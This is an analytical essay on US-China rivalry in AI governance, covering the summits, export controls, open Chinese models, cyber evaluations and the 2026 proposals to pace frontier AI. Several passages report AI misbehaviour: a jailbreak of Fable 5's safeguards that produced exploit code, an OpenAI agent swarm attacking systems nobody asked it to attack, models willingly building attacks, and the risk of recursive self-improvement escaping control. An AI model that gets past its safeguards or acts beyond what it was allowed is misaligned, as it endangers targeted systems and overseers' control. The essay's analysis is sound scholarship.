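China helped define the danger. It endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and three prominent Chinese scientists helped oversee the International AI Safety Report, the scientific assessment that the summit commissioned. But Britain chose the topic, and many developing countries would have preferred to talk about access. In an interview with Xinhua, *专家：中国推动人工智能全球治理迈向体系化新阶段* (2026), the head of a Singapore institute on the digital economy argued that governance which only controls risk, without helping poorer countries build AI, would create a new inequality.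 This complaint about priorities does not show that anyone exaggerated the risks.

The institutes that began by testing the most capable models belong to the United States and its partners, and they intended to develop common testing methods and promote them as standards. The design of a test can favour one side even if nobody intends it. For example, anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, but outsiders can also examine it for faults. Such a model will score lower if the test measures how easily criminals could misuse it, and higher if the test rewards outside inspection. Fu Ying has argued for openness against Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian scientist who leads the International AI Safety Report and has warned about releasing powerful models this way. Chinese companies have more to lose than American ones from the outcome of this dispute.

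The premise about markets has little support. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), some participants did suggest that voluntary commitments would eventually need the force of law, and that developers might have to prove a model safe before releasing it. But the summits adopted no such rule, and the network cannot keep a product off the market. The EU comes closest, because its AI Office serves as its safety institute and also helps enforce the AI Act, a binding law. The European Commission had proposed that law in 2021, before the first summit.

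A cautious government may still prepare for the possibility. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official in Beijing is 90 per cent sure that the group will go on writing the tests, and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it will then use them to control access to markets. The chance of both is 18 per cent. This is too low to justify calling the summits a plot, but high enough to justify modest precautions, such as a Chinese institute with a claim to a seat or a Chinese set of tests. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that the authorities had begun to build such a set of tests.

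The record partly supports the suspicion that the summits were meant to shape standards, but it gives almost no support to the suspicions that they were meant to freeze a lead or slow a competitor. Nothing agreed at the summits limited how fast anyone could improve a model, so they could not freeze a lead. The testing plan also applied first to the companies that took part in it, most of them American, so it was probably not meant to slow a competitor.

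### Why China was outside

The Western reply to the charge of exclusion is that Britain invited China at the start, and that governments chose partners for closer work by trust and technical ability. Britain did invite China, but technical ability is a poor explanation for the later choices, since China is second only to the United States in AI and well ahead of several countries in the leaders' group. China's lack of an institute in May 2024 doesn't explain them either, because South Korea and Canada joined the plan when they had only announced theirs. Of the two criteria in the Bletchley testing statement, "aligned interests" must have been the reason China was left out.

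Security is a better reason for part of China's exclusion. To test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, experts have to write down what that person would need to know, and a government might reasonably hesitate to share that with a rival's military researchers. But this concern applies only to the contents of certain tests and does not explain why China could not attend a session that produced a declaration of general principles.

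China took part in the Seoul ministers' meeting but did not endorse the resulting statement, and it may have passed up a chance to back the testing plan at Bletchley. Its absence from the statement was therefore mostly its own decision, although its exclusion from the network was mostly by design. Each probably encouraged the other, because a government that expects to be left out of the network has less reason to endorse the work of the wider ministers' meeting.

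Vance's speech complicates the idea that the United States used safety rules to protect its lead in AI. If testing and standards had been doing that, an administration determined to win the AI race should have kept them. Instead it mocked "hand-wringing about safety" and left its own network short of money. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a belief, common among officials and companies in several countries, that safety rules are a handicap a nation cannot accept while a rival is catching up.

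The speech is not conclusive about the earlier period, since the Biden administration helped build the network and may have valued it partly as a source of influence. A sceptic in Beijing could also reply that Washington dropped the commitments that affected American companies but kept the chip controls, which affect China. That fairly describes American policy in early 2025, but if Washington was using AI policy to hold China back, it was doing so through export controls rather than safety tests.

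## Restricted American models and open Chinese models

In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to two AI models, citing national security. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* reports that this was believed to be the first such order aimed at particular models instead of the chips that run them. That same month, the Chinese company Z.ai released a model that anyone could download and that was only months behind the American ones.

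Each side presents its way of releasing AI as the responsible one. Americans argue that a model able to break into computers should go only to people they trust. Chinese officials and scholars argue that no country should decide who may use the technology. Each side suspects that the other's policy is a bid for control.

### Three American decisions about access

In April 2026 Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding software flaws. Goldstein (2026) writes in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that it could find more than ten thousand flaws in networks that people had believed were highly secure. Anthropic gave access only to selected organizations, through a cyber defence scheme called Project Glasswing.

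But the ability to find flaws can be used to break in as well as to make repairs. Goldstein mentions reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency, the American electronic spy agency, for offensive operations, presumably against China and Iran. An official in Beijing could not easily tell whether the restricted model was for defence or attack, and Jervis argues that such ambiguity makes a security dilemma worse.

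On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. It released Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, to the public and Mythos 5, which had fewer, to Glasswing partners. Three days later the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, forbade the company to give either version to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. His letter cited laws on civilian technology with intelligence uses but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

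Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the order was issued because Amazon researchers had got past Fable's safeguards and prompted it to identify several software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that every model it tested could write the same code, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If so, the order did not keep this ability from anyone, though Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent legal process.

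Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. The Commerce Department allowed some American organizations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

The order had also cut off American allies, and G7 leaders discussed it when they met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. Some delegates proposed a scheme for "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, and discussed it mainly with Lutnick, according to The Star's *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). Stargardter, in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, reported that the partners would use the models to strengthen their defences against rivals such as China. French president Emmanuel Macron argued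 that nobody would buy American AI if they feared Washington could shut it off at any moment. German chancellor Friedrich Merz told reporters that the technology's potential should be available to "all countries", according to The National (2026), but a list of trusted partners would have excluded some.

### The Chinese reading

In *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, a commentary in the state newspaper China Daily, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared the June order to Cold War tactics. They saw in it Washington's "tightening grip" on frontier AI and called the use of old export-control methods on AI "naive and futile".

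Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, describes three stages of American policy in a Guancha.cn interview, *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026). The first Trump administration restricted particular Chinese companies, such as Huawei. The Biden administration targeted everything China needs to build frontier AI, from chip design to memory. The second Trump administration also wants the rest of the world to adopt American models, hardware and standards. She expects that Washington could shut Chinese models out of the American market without announcing a ban, by using procurement rules, sanctions lists and security warnings to make them risky for American companies to use.

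The June order fits poorly with the idea of a blockade against China. It named no country and affected French and Japanese users as much as Chinese ones. An American company lost nearly three weeks of sales of its best product, and the order ended after the company changed its safeguards. Officials did talk about competition, but mostly when relaxing the restrictions. After the partial clearance, a Commerce Department spokesman said his colleagues had worked to keep America "the global leader in AI" while protecting security, according to Fortune (2026). Lutnick said that approving Fable 5 would "strengthen America's leadership in AI", as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported. This suggests they saw wide use of American models as a source of strength, which supports Cai's account better than Wang and Zhang's.

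The American plans for other countries are better evidence of an effort to exclude China. The trusted-partner scheme would deliberately separate friends from rivals. Semafor cites a Reuters report that the White House was drafting plans to make countries choose between the American and Chinese camps in AI and stay out of Beijing's framework.

### Open models as a public good and as a danger

Chinese officials present open models as something China gives to the world. Cai makes the practical case that these models are cheap to run and easy to adapt to local needs, so they can help countries such as France and Japan depend less on a single supplier. She adds that the aim should not be to replace dependence on the United States with dependence on China. The June order strengthened her case for open models, because foreign companies that relied on Fable 5 lost access overnight, while a company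 running a downloaded Chinese model could have kept using it.

That permanence is a drawback if a model turns out to be dangerous. When Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June, security researchers worried that it would make AI hacking much cheaper, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Critics also think Chinese developers take too little care before release. The Russian news site SecurityLab (2026) reported that only nine of 857 releases had a public risk assessment before launch.

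Z.ai was more careful with its next model, GLM-5.3. It announced the model in August but held back the parameters for about two weeks to finish safety assessments, and it promised to limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users. Baptista and Chen quote an expert who believed that no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before. The arrangement borrowed from Anthropic's Glasswing, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic restrict their most capable hacking models permanently. A two-week delay gives defenders some time to prepare, but the developer has little control over the model once its parameters are released.

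Americans also see open Chinese models as a campaign for market share. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls advanced Chinese AI a "serious and growing threat" to national security. One of its concerns is that prices up to 17 times lower than those of similar American models could make users dependent on China. The editors of a Chinese translation carried by the news site Huxiu (2026) replied that the United States itself had used the world's dependence on its software as a weapon, for example against Russia. In their view, the report raises security threats to lobby for suppressing China. Goldstein is just as suspicious of China, writing that it has shown some interest in safeguards, but "largely to dull the U.S. edge".

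### Di Dongsheng's plan for winning markets

Di Dongsheng, a professor and deputy dean at the School of International Studies of Renmin University in Beijing, has openly described open models as a means of winning the competition. In his September 2025 essay *China's AI Strategy*, he argues that markets outside the two countries will decide the contest. More than six billion people live there, and he expects that whichever country's AI gathers their data and earns money from them will improve faster.

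He therefore urges China to use "state subsidies, financial support, diplomatic pressure" to persuade as many countries as possible to adopt its AI, from household robots to military systems. He writes that China should do this with a "land-grabbing" mentality and sell at a loss if necessary. He likens the open-source approach to Mao Zedong's strategy of encircling the cities from the countryside.

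The essay is direct evidence that a well-connected scholar holds this aim. Di often exchanges views with officials at the Foreign Ministry and the state planning agency, so some of them have probably heard his argument. But the essay does not show that the government has adopted his plan, and he writes mainly about what China *should* do. He says the open-source approach "objectively" frustrates American hopes of monopoly, which describes its effect and leaves open what the developers intended.

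The United States shares this aim, since the White House's 2025 plan called for exporting American AI to the world. A model sold at a loss could also still be safe. The claim of a safety gap therefore needs separate evidence, and the most detailed public evidence comes from the US government.

### What the American tests found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, has published evaluations of Chinese models since September 2025. It concluded in the first that DeepSeek models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. It later tested newer models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai.

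CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the fullest account of its methods. Testers downloaded the model and ran it on their own servers with Z.ai's recommended settings. To check their setup, they reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. They then gave it and several American models the same tests. In ExploitBench, for example, a model receives 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser, and its score depends on how far it gets towards taking control. The table gives some of the results as percentages.

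| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exploiting browser flaws** (ExploitBench, public) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| **Hacking puzzles** (CTF-Archive, public) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| **Rewriting programs in another language** (PortBench, private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| **Fixing faults in real software** (SWE-Bench Verified, public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
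| **High-school mathematics** (SMT 2025, public) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused when testers asked it to build working attacks in ten ExploitBench tasks. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, but less often than other Chinese models.

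A joint test with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) followed within days. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's new model scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench. The model gained full control of its target in none of the 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got through 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one would usually be harder to break into.

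NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, has since added a publication on GLM-5.3 to its list. Irregular, a private security firm, found that the model completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, as 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reported.

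### The distillation dispute

American companies accuse Chinese developers of reaching these levels partly by distillation, which means training on answers from American models. This costs much less than developing the same abilities independently, and the copy may have the original's skills without its safeguards. Limiting access to a model like Mythos Preview keeps it from criminals and makes it harder for competitors to copy, so no one can tell from the restriction alone which purpose mattered more.

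The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weak hacking scores. This is plausible, because American safeguards block many dangerous answers, so a model trained on American models' outputs would have few such answers to learn from. But a shortage of computing power could produce the same scores, so they can't settle the accusation that Kimi K3 was distilled from American models.

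China Daily's *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026) answers American complaints about distillation by arguing that a new voluntary American framework exempts Chinese open-weight models from government safety testing and so leaves American companies free to distill them. The two cases differ because Chinese developers chose to give these models away, whereas the American companies are complaining about distillation of models they kept closed. China Daily's stronger point is that exempting Chinese models is inconsistent if Washington thinks they are dangerous, although CAISI does test some of them after release.

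Cai says little about whether the accusations are true. She attributes American alarm over Kimi K3 to its low cost, openness and ability, and to the failure of chip controls to stop China from approaching the frontier. But she recommends that Chinese developers keep better records of where their technology comes from. Such records could help an innocent company defend itself.

### What would make a test of a rival's model believable

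Almost any result from CAISI could serve American interests. Low scores for Chinese models help promote American AI, while high scores or weak safeguards can be used to argue for restricting Chinese AI. A sceptical reader in Beijing therefore has to judge CAISI by its methods. Lutnick made the testing look less neutral when he presented the 2025 DeepSeek report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", a phrase from the press release quoted in Longterm Wiki's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

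CAISI is fairly open about its methods. It names most of its tests, describes its settings and reports results that favour the Chinese model. None of the publicly known attacks it tried hijacked GLM-5.2 when it was working as an agent. CAISI also used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests. Without that prompt, the scores would have been 5 to 10 per cent lower.

Some of the tests are private, however, because developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or not. GLM-5.2 trails Mythos Preview by 14 points on the public test of fixing software and by 38 on the private test of rewriting it. Z.ai's public score may be inflated, or the private test may be harder, and outsiders cannot tell which. Some smaller details are also missing. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 on ExploitBench in its own report and at 24 in the joint report, which gives no reason for the change. Shen (2026)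 noted in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the American models compared with Kimi K3, which averaged 76.2 per cent, were not named.

CAISI runs the same tests on American models, but mostly for comparison. All the evaluations of named models on NIST's list since September 2025 are of Chinese models. CAISI did test Fable 5's safeguards, and the public knows from Anthropic that CAISI found them "extraordinarily strong". A published report on an American model's failures, in the same format, would do more to persuade a Chinese reader than another report on DeepSeek.

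Outside testers have examined some of the same models. UK AISI ran its own hacking tests on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which it chose as candidates for the most capable open-weight model at hacking. But Britain and Japan are American allies, so a suspicious official in Beijing may discount their findings. Chinese researchers could download GLM-5.2 and repeat the tests on it, or at least the public ones. They cannot repeat the tests of American models' abilities, because CAISI ran those with some safeguards switched off, on versions that the public cannot use. In this respect, Chinese openness makes claims about Chinese models easier to check than claims about American ones.

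Cai thinks the two countries could, without exchanging trade secrets, develop common tests for malicious code, help with biological weapons, and agents that depart from human goals. They could start with an open Chinese model, since testers in both countries can already run identical copies and compare scores.

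## The 2026 American calls to slow frontier AI

Common tests such as those Cai describes would apply to models that already exist. In the summer and autumn of 2026, more than a thousand people at American AI companies argued that the world also needed pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the most detailed proposals, which combined a plan for slowing American companies with measures for slowing China. Critics in Beijing called this containment, while critics in Washington said it would help China take the lead.

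### From a conditional pause to a speed limit

The series began on 4 June with Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark on how far AI already speeds up AI research. By May, the company's model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic added to its software. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark warn that this overstates the gain in productivity. People still chose most of the goals. Favaro and Clark worry about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. Small faults in today's models could then compound across generations until people lost control.

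Favaro and Clark wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause, and that Anthropic expected to do so if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. They did not call for an immediate stop. A pause would require well-funded companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions and agree on what starts it, what ends it and who decides. The companies would also have to check on each other, which Favaro and Clark consider much harder than checking on missiles because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos. A company that secretly continued could take the lead. They think a pause by only one company would mainly change which company is ahead.

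Within a week, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a law that Washington could pass alone. It would bind Anthropic as well as its competitors. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted the government to require tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

In July, employees of several companies released a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who also signed, added that going slower would help but that nobody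 was willing to stop alone. The statement does not name China or mention chips, so it gives a suspicious reader in Beijing little to object to. It also sets no limit on anyone, so signing it required nothing of the companies.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September and gave two reasons for wanting to slow AI development. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own next generation. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. He thought that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could have learned little about controlling strong models from the weak ones available then. He argued that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce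 the danger.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with employee-level access who would check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic immediately committed to this step. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

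In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned parts of this plan into five principles for an American law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Amodei argued that stopping AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also restated the third step more bluntly, saying the United States should seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

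The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also wants to pace frontier AI development. ABC News notes that OpenAI, like Anthropic, has said the United States must protect its lead and has also called for cooperation with China on safety.

### Why Amodei wants to slow China as well

Chinese readers could see in Amodei's own words that he wanted to preserve America's lead. He wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He asked Washington to keep chips and chip-making machines from China, stop smuggling and remote use of foreign data centres, and crack down on distillation. The Global Times quotes his hope that these measures would "widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years.

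Anthropic had explained its position on China four months earlier in *2028* (2026), a paper published on 14 May, while President Trump was visiting Beijing. The paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In the good one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese models and the gap is growing. In the bad one, Chinese models are only a few months behind and Chinese data centres spread through poorer countries. Anthropic wrote that if Washington acted soon, it might be possible to "lock in" the larger lead. By July, the company was calling for tighter export controls because distillation was helping Chinese rivals close the gap, according to Seth's *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (2026).

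Amodei joins the two aims mainly because he thinks an American slowdown can last only as long as the American lead. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes him as saying that any slowdown must be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. If American companies slowed by more than that, Chinese projects would pull ahead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him as expecting that Chinese developers would then run the risks of losing control that American companies were working to prevent. If they avoided those risks, he expects that China could use AI to dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones.

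Suppose, with invented numbers, that American companies are eight months ahead and slow to half speed while Chinese companies continue at full speed. After a year, the Americans have done six months' worth of work and the Chinese twelve, so the lead is down to two months, and it disappears four months later. If chip controls hold the Chinese companies to three-quarters speed, the lead lasts 32 months instead of 16. If the controls hold them to less than half speed, the lead grows even though the Americans have slowed down. On this reasoning, the controls allow American companies to slow down without soon losing their lead. A Chinese reader can do the same sums and conclude that Chinese companies would be held back so that American companies could be cautious.

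The *2028* paper adds that in a close race, companies in both countries will release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. Anthropic also expects China to negotiate more seriously about safety if the United States is well ahead. It notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results by 2025. It also worries that China's government, which already uses AI for censorship and surveillance, would use better AI for more of both.

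Someone who sincerely feared advanced AI could hold these reasons. But the *2028* paper doesn't commit the United States or Anthropic to use a longer lead to slow down. In its good scenario, American companies keep releasing much stronger models and American AI runs the world economy. The promise to use the lead for caution came only in September.

Bauschard doubts that a large lead would be safe even for the country that held it. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI if they thought American companies were close to a decisive breakthrough. He writes that an overwhelming American lead "could look like a closing window" to Beijing. Mueller described the same danger in his reply to Fearon. Bauschard also asks how a better model would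 lead to a better army, since a country would still have to build the drones.

### Who spoke for Beijing

The Chinese Foreign Ministry's answer was milder than much of what the press printed. On 14 September, its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, warned against fearmongering. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) presented his warning as a response to the American executives' calls for a slowdown. According to the Chinese newspaper Legal Daily (2026), however, a reporter had asked about American companies that call China's AI a threat, and Guo objected to people "spreading all kinds of threat narratives". If Legal Daily's account is right, he was complaining about how Americans describe China and had not yet given a view on slower development.

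A day later a reporter asked Guo directly about the calls to slow down. According to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he said that because AI was developing so fast, countries should promptly strengthen safeguards "to prevent it from getting out of control". He pointed to a new version of China's AI safety framework, which the authorities had released on the 14th, and said that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone. He did not accuse Amodei of containment, and he neither accepted nor rejected the idea of pacing.

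The Commerce Ministry, which Stan had also named, was replying to three American security agencies, not to Amodei. The agencies had just accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation. Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), a translation of the ministry's statement, is dated 9 September, three days before Amodei's essay appeared. Treating the statement as a reply to Amodei turns a complaint about a government's accusation into an official verdict on a private citizen's safety proposal.

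The Global Times used the harshest language, but its editorial also made a safety argument, The Straits Times reported. The editorial said that shutting China out would raise the risk of losing control of AI, presumably because researchers in the two countries would learn less from each other's mistakes.

Three experts gave the newspaper narrower criticisms. Xiao Qian, vice dean of an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thought Amodei wanted to protect his company from cheap, open Chinese models. Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms policy, found it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to slow China down. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said a company becomes "strategic infrastructure" when people believe its product will decide the fate of nations, which raises its value. Liu still warned readers to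 take the long-term risks seriously. The state newspaper chose all three, so they are not a representative sample of Chinese expert opinion.

According to Zhang, many Chinese analysts look first for a financial motive. She describes telling a well-informed Chinese acquaintance in Seoul that Amodei prefers democracy and thinks AI will bring enormous power, so he wants democracies to have that power first. The acquaintance was baffled that this was the whole explanation. Zhang thinks such analysts use reasonable methods but underestimate how many Americans mean what they say and how much Americans disagree with each other.

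Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher whose blog post she translates, fears what AI will do to his profession but keeps building it because competitors would do so anyway. Like Amodei, he thinks he must continue because the wrong people would otherwise win. He counts Amodei's company, Anthropic, among those people, and compares Anthropic having permanent control of the best AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

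### The Fudan analysis

A more careful Chinese critique had appeared in June, before the argument over the September essay. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), by Yao Xu and four colleagues, identified three problems with the conditional pause in the report on AI building AI.

The first problem is verification. Nuclear weapons need missile silos and large plants that inspectors can find, whereas a company can train a model secretly in a private data centre. Yao and colleagues point out that there are no agreed standards for checking a pause and no independent body to do it. Secrecy is also growing. On 1 May the US Department of Defense announced agreements with eight technology companies to run their AI on its classified networks. Favaro and Clark had found some hope in the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but missiles change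 slowly, while AI companies update their models every few weeks or months. Models could pass through several generations before negotiators finished. A pause would also miss thousands of start-ups, university laboratories and open-source developers.

The analysts then turn to Anthropic's financial interests. The company filed confidentially for a share listing on 1 June, a week after investors had valued it at $965 billion, and published its report three days later. Its reputation for safety sets it apart from competitors and probably raises its valuation. The figures on AI's acceleration are also evidence to investors of how capable Anthropic's products are. The company said only vaguely that it was willing to slow down, and it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 five days after the report. Yao and colleagues add that Amodei did not sign the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, when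 his company was worth much less.

Yao and colleagues' remaining objection is to Anthropic's ties to American national security. The company launched a version of Claude for security agencies in June 2025 and won a Defense Department contract the next month. It refuses to let the government use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Yao and colleagues argue that these limits mainly protect people in the United States and still allow foreign intelligence work. They conclude that a company whose engineers reportedly help the National Security Agency with offensive operations is a poor advocate for a worldwide pause.

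The point about verification is sound, and Favaro and Clark had conceded most of it. The evidence about money shows that Anthropic had something to gain, but not whether the company believed its own warning. Amodei has since said that he was absent in 2023 because a pause would have been useless then. His explanation is plausible, though he gave it after his critics had raised the question.

In their section on national security, Yao and colleagues discount evidence against their reading. In February 2026 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to drop its two limits, and the company refused. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Defense Secretary labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic said in court that this would cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. Yao and colleagues report all of this but treat it as part of the company's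 "safety narrative". A company that cared only about its image could have built a good one without risking so much revenue. If Yao and colleagues count both working with the government and defying it against Anthropic, they are close to a bad-faith model. One of the limits, a ban on fully autonomous weapons, would also protect people outside the United States.

The analysis also contains some errors. Yao and colleagues write that Anthropic expected recursive self-improvement within two years, but Favaro and Clark gave no date. Yao and colleagues also say that a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to match Claude's 52-fold speed-up of a training program, but Favaro and Clark gave that time for a fourfold speed-up.

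The Fudan team warns that states could use a company's pause plan as a tool of rivalry, but it does not claim that Anthropic designed the plan to hold China back, and it does not mention the *2028* paper. It mostly portrays Anthropic as a company protecting its own interests, as several Americans had already done.

### The same suspicion in Washington

One of them was David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers and former White House chief adviser on AI. According to Fudan University, Sacks argued in June that Anthropic compares frontier AI to nuclear weapons while continuing to build it, and wants the government to protect its position. He thought its real aim was to suppress cheaper open-source competitors. Altman had earlier dismissed Anthropic's warnings as "fear-based marketing", but he endorsed the call to slow down in September. The analyst Holger Mueller asked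 whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the market or to slow competitors while it regrouped. These are the first two of the three suspicions, applied to companies instead of countries.

Trump's objection was about China. On 14 September he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger and said he wanted to keep the American lead. He has claimed that stronger regulation could let China overtake the United States, according to ABC News. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with him. Trump and Amodei both think the United States should stay ahead, and Amodei cites Trump's Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, on the danger of a Chinese lead. They disagree about whether American companies can slow down without losing the American lead.

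Critics in Washington and Beijing can reach opposite verdicts on the plan because each side expects the measures that hurt it to succeed and the measures that hurt the other to fail. Critics in Washington worry that American companies would comply with the slowdown while China smuggled chips, copied American models and caught up. In Beijing, critics worry that the chip controls would work and the American slowdown would turn out to be mostly talk. The objection that the plan favors Anthropic doesn't depend on either guess, since testing rules can burden small competitors whatever happens in China.

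Amodei also had to address Washington and Beijing in the same essay. An American president who believes that slowing down helps China will not support a slowdown unless somebody promises to protect the American lead, but that promise alarms Beijing. Omitting it would have made the essay more acceptable in China and probably less acceptable in the White House. The July statement omitted it, but its signers were asking only for research into tools.

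Critics in each country borrow from those in the other. The Global Times quoted the American investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who said that Amodei was arguing for concentrating power in Anthropic. Yao and colleagues relied on remarks by Sacks and Altman. Chinese readers could reasonably give such remarks extra weight, because they came from Americans with no wish to help China. But neither Sacks nor Altman is neutral, since Sacks opposes AI regulation and Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor.

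### What the proposals would cost Anthropic

The company asked for some measures that would burden it and for others that would burden only its rivals.

| Measure | Who would bear most of the cost | What Anthropic did itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** (June) | Every developer near the frontier | Expected to join if the others verifiably did |
| **Mandatory testing** (June) | All American frontier companies | Asked for a law that would bind it |
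| **Embedded evaluators** (September) | Each company that admits them | Committed alone, and had begun by November |
| **Limits on the pace of progress** (September) | All American frontier companies | Called for coordination, then reported voluntary first steps in November |
| **Chip and equipment controls** | Chinese developers, and companies that sell to them | Gave up nothing |
| **Crackdown on distillation** | Chinese developers | Stood to gain |

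The June pause was the least demanding of these offers. Anthropic would have to stop only after others had built a verification system, which does not yet exist, and had agreed to use it. It released two new models five days later. This did not break the promise, since Favaro and Clark had said that stopping alone would achieve little, but it shows how little the promise required at the time. They did promise to help build the verification system, which a company hoping to avoid a pause would have less reason to do.

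Embedded evaluators expose a company to more risk, because outsiders with an employee's access can find embarrassing faults and report them. Anthropic accepted this risk before any law or competitor forced it to. Amodei notes that the voluntary commitments in September's White House accord later encouraged similar steps across the industry. Even Shultz, who dislikes almost everything Amodei says about China, welcomed the evaluators, though he expects companies to obstruct them.

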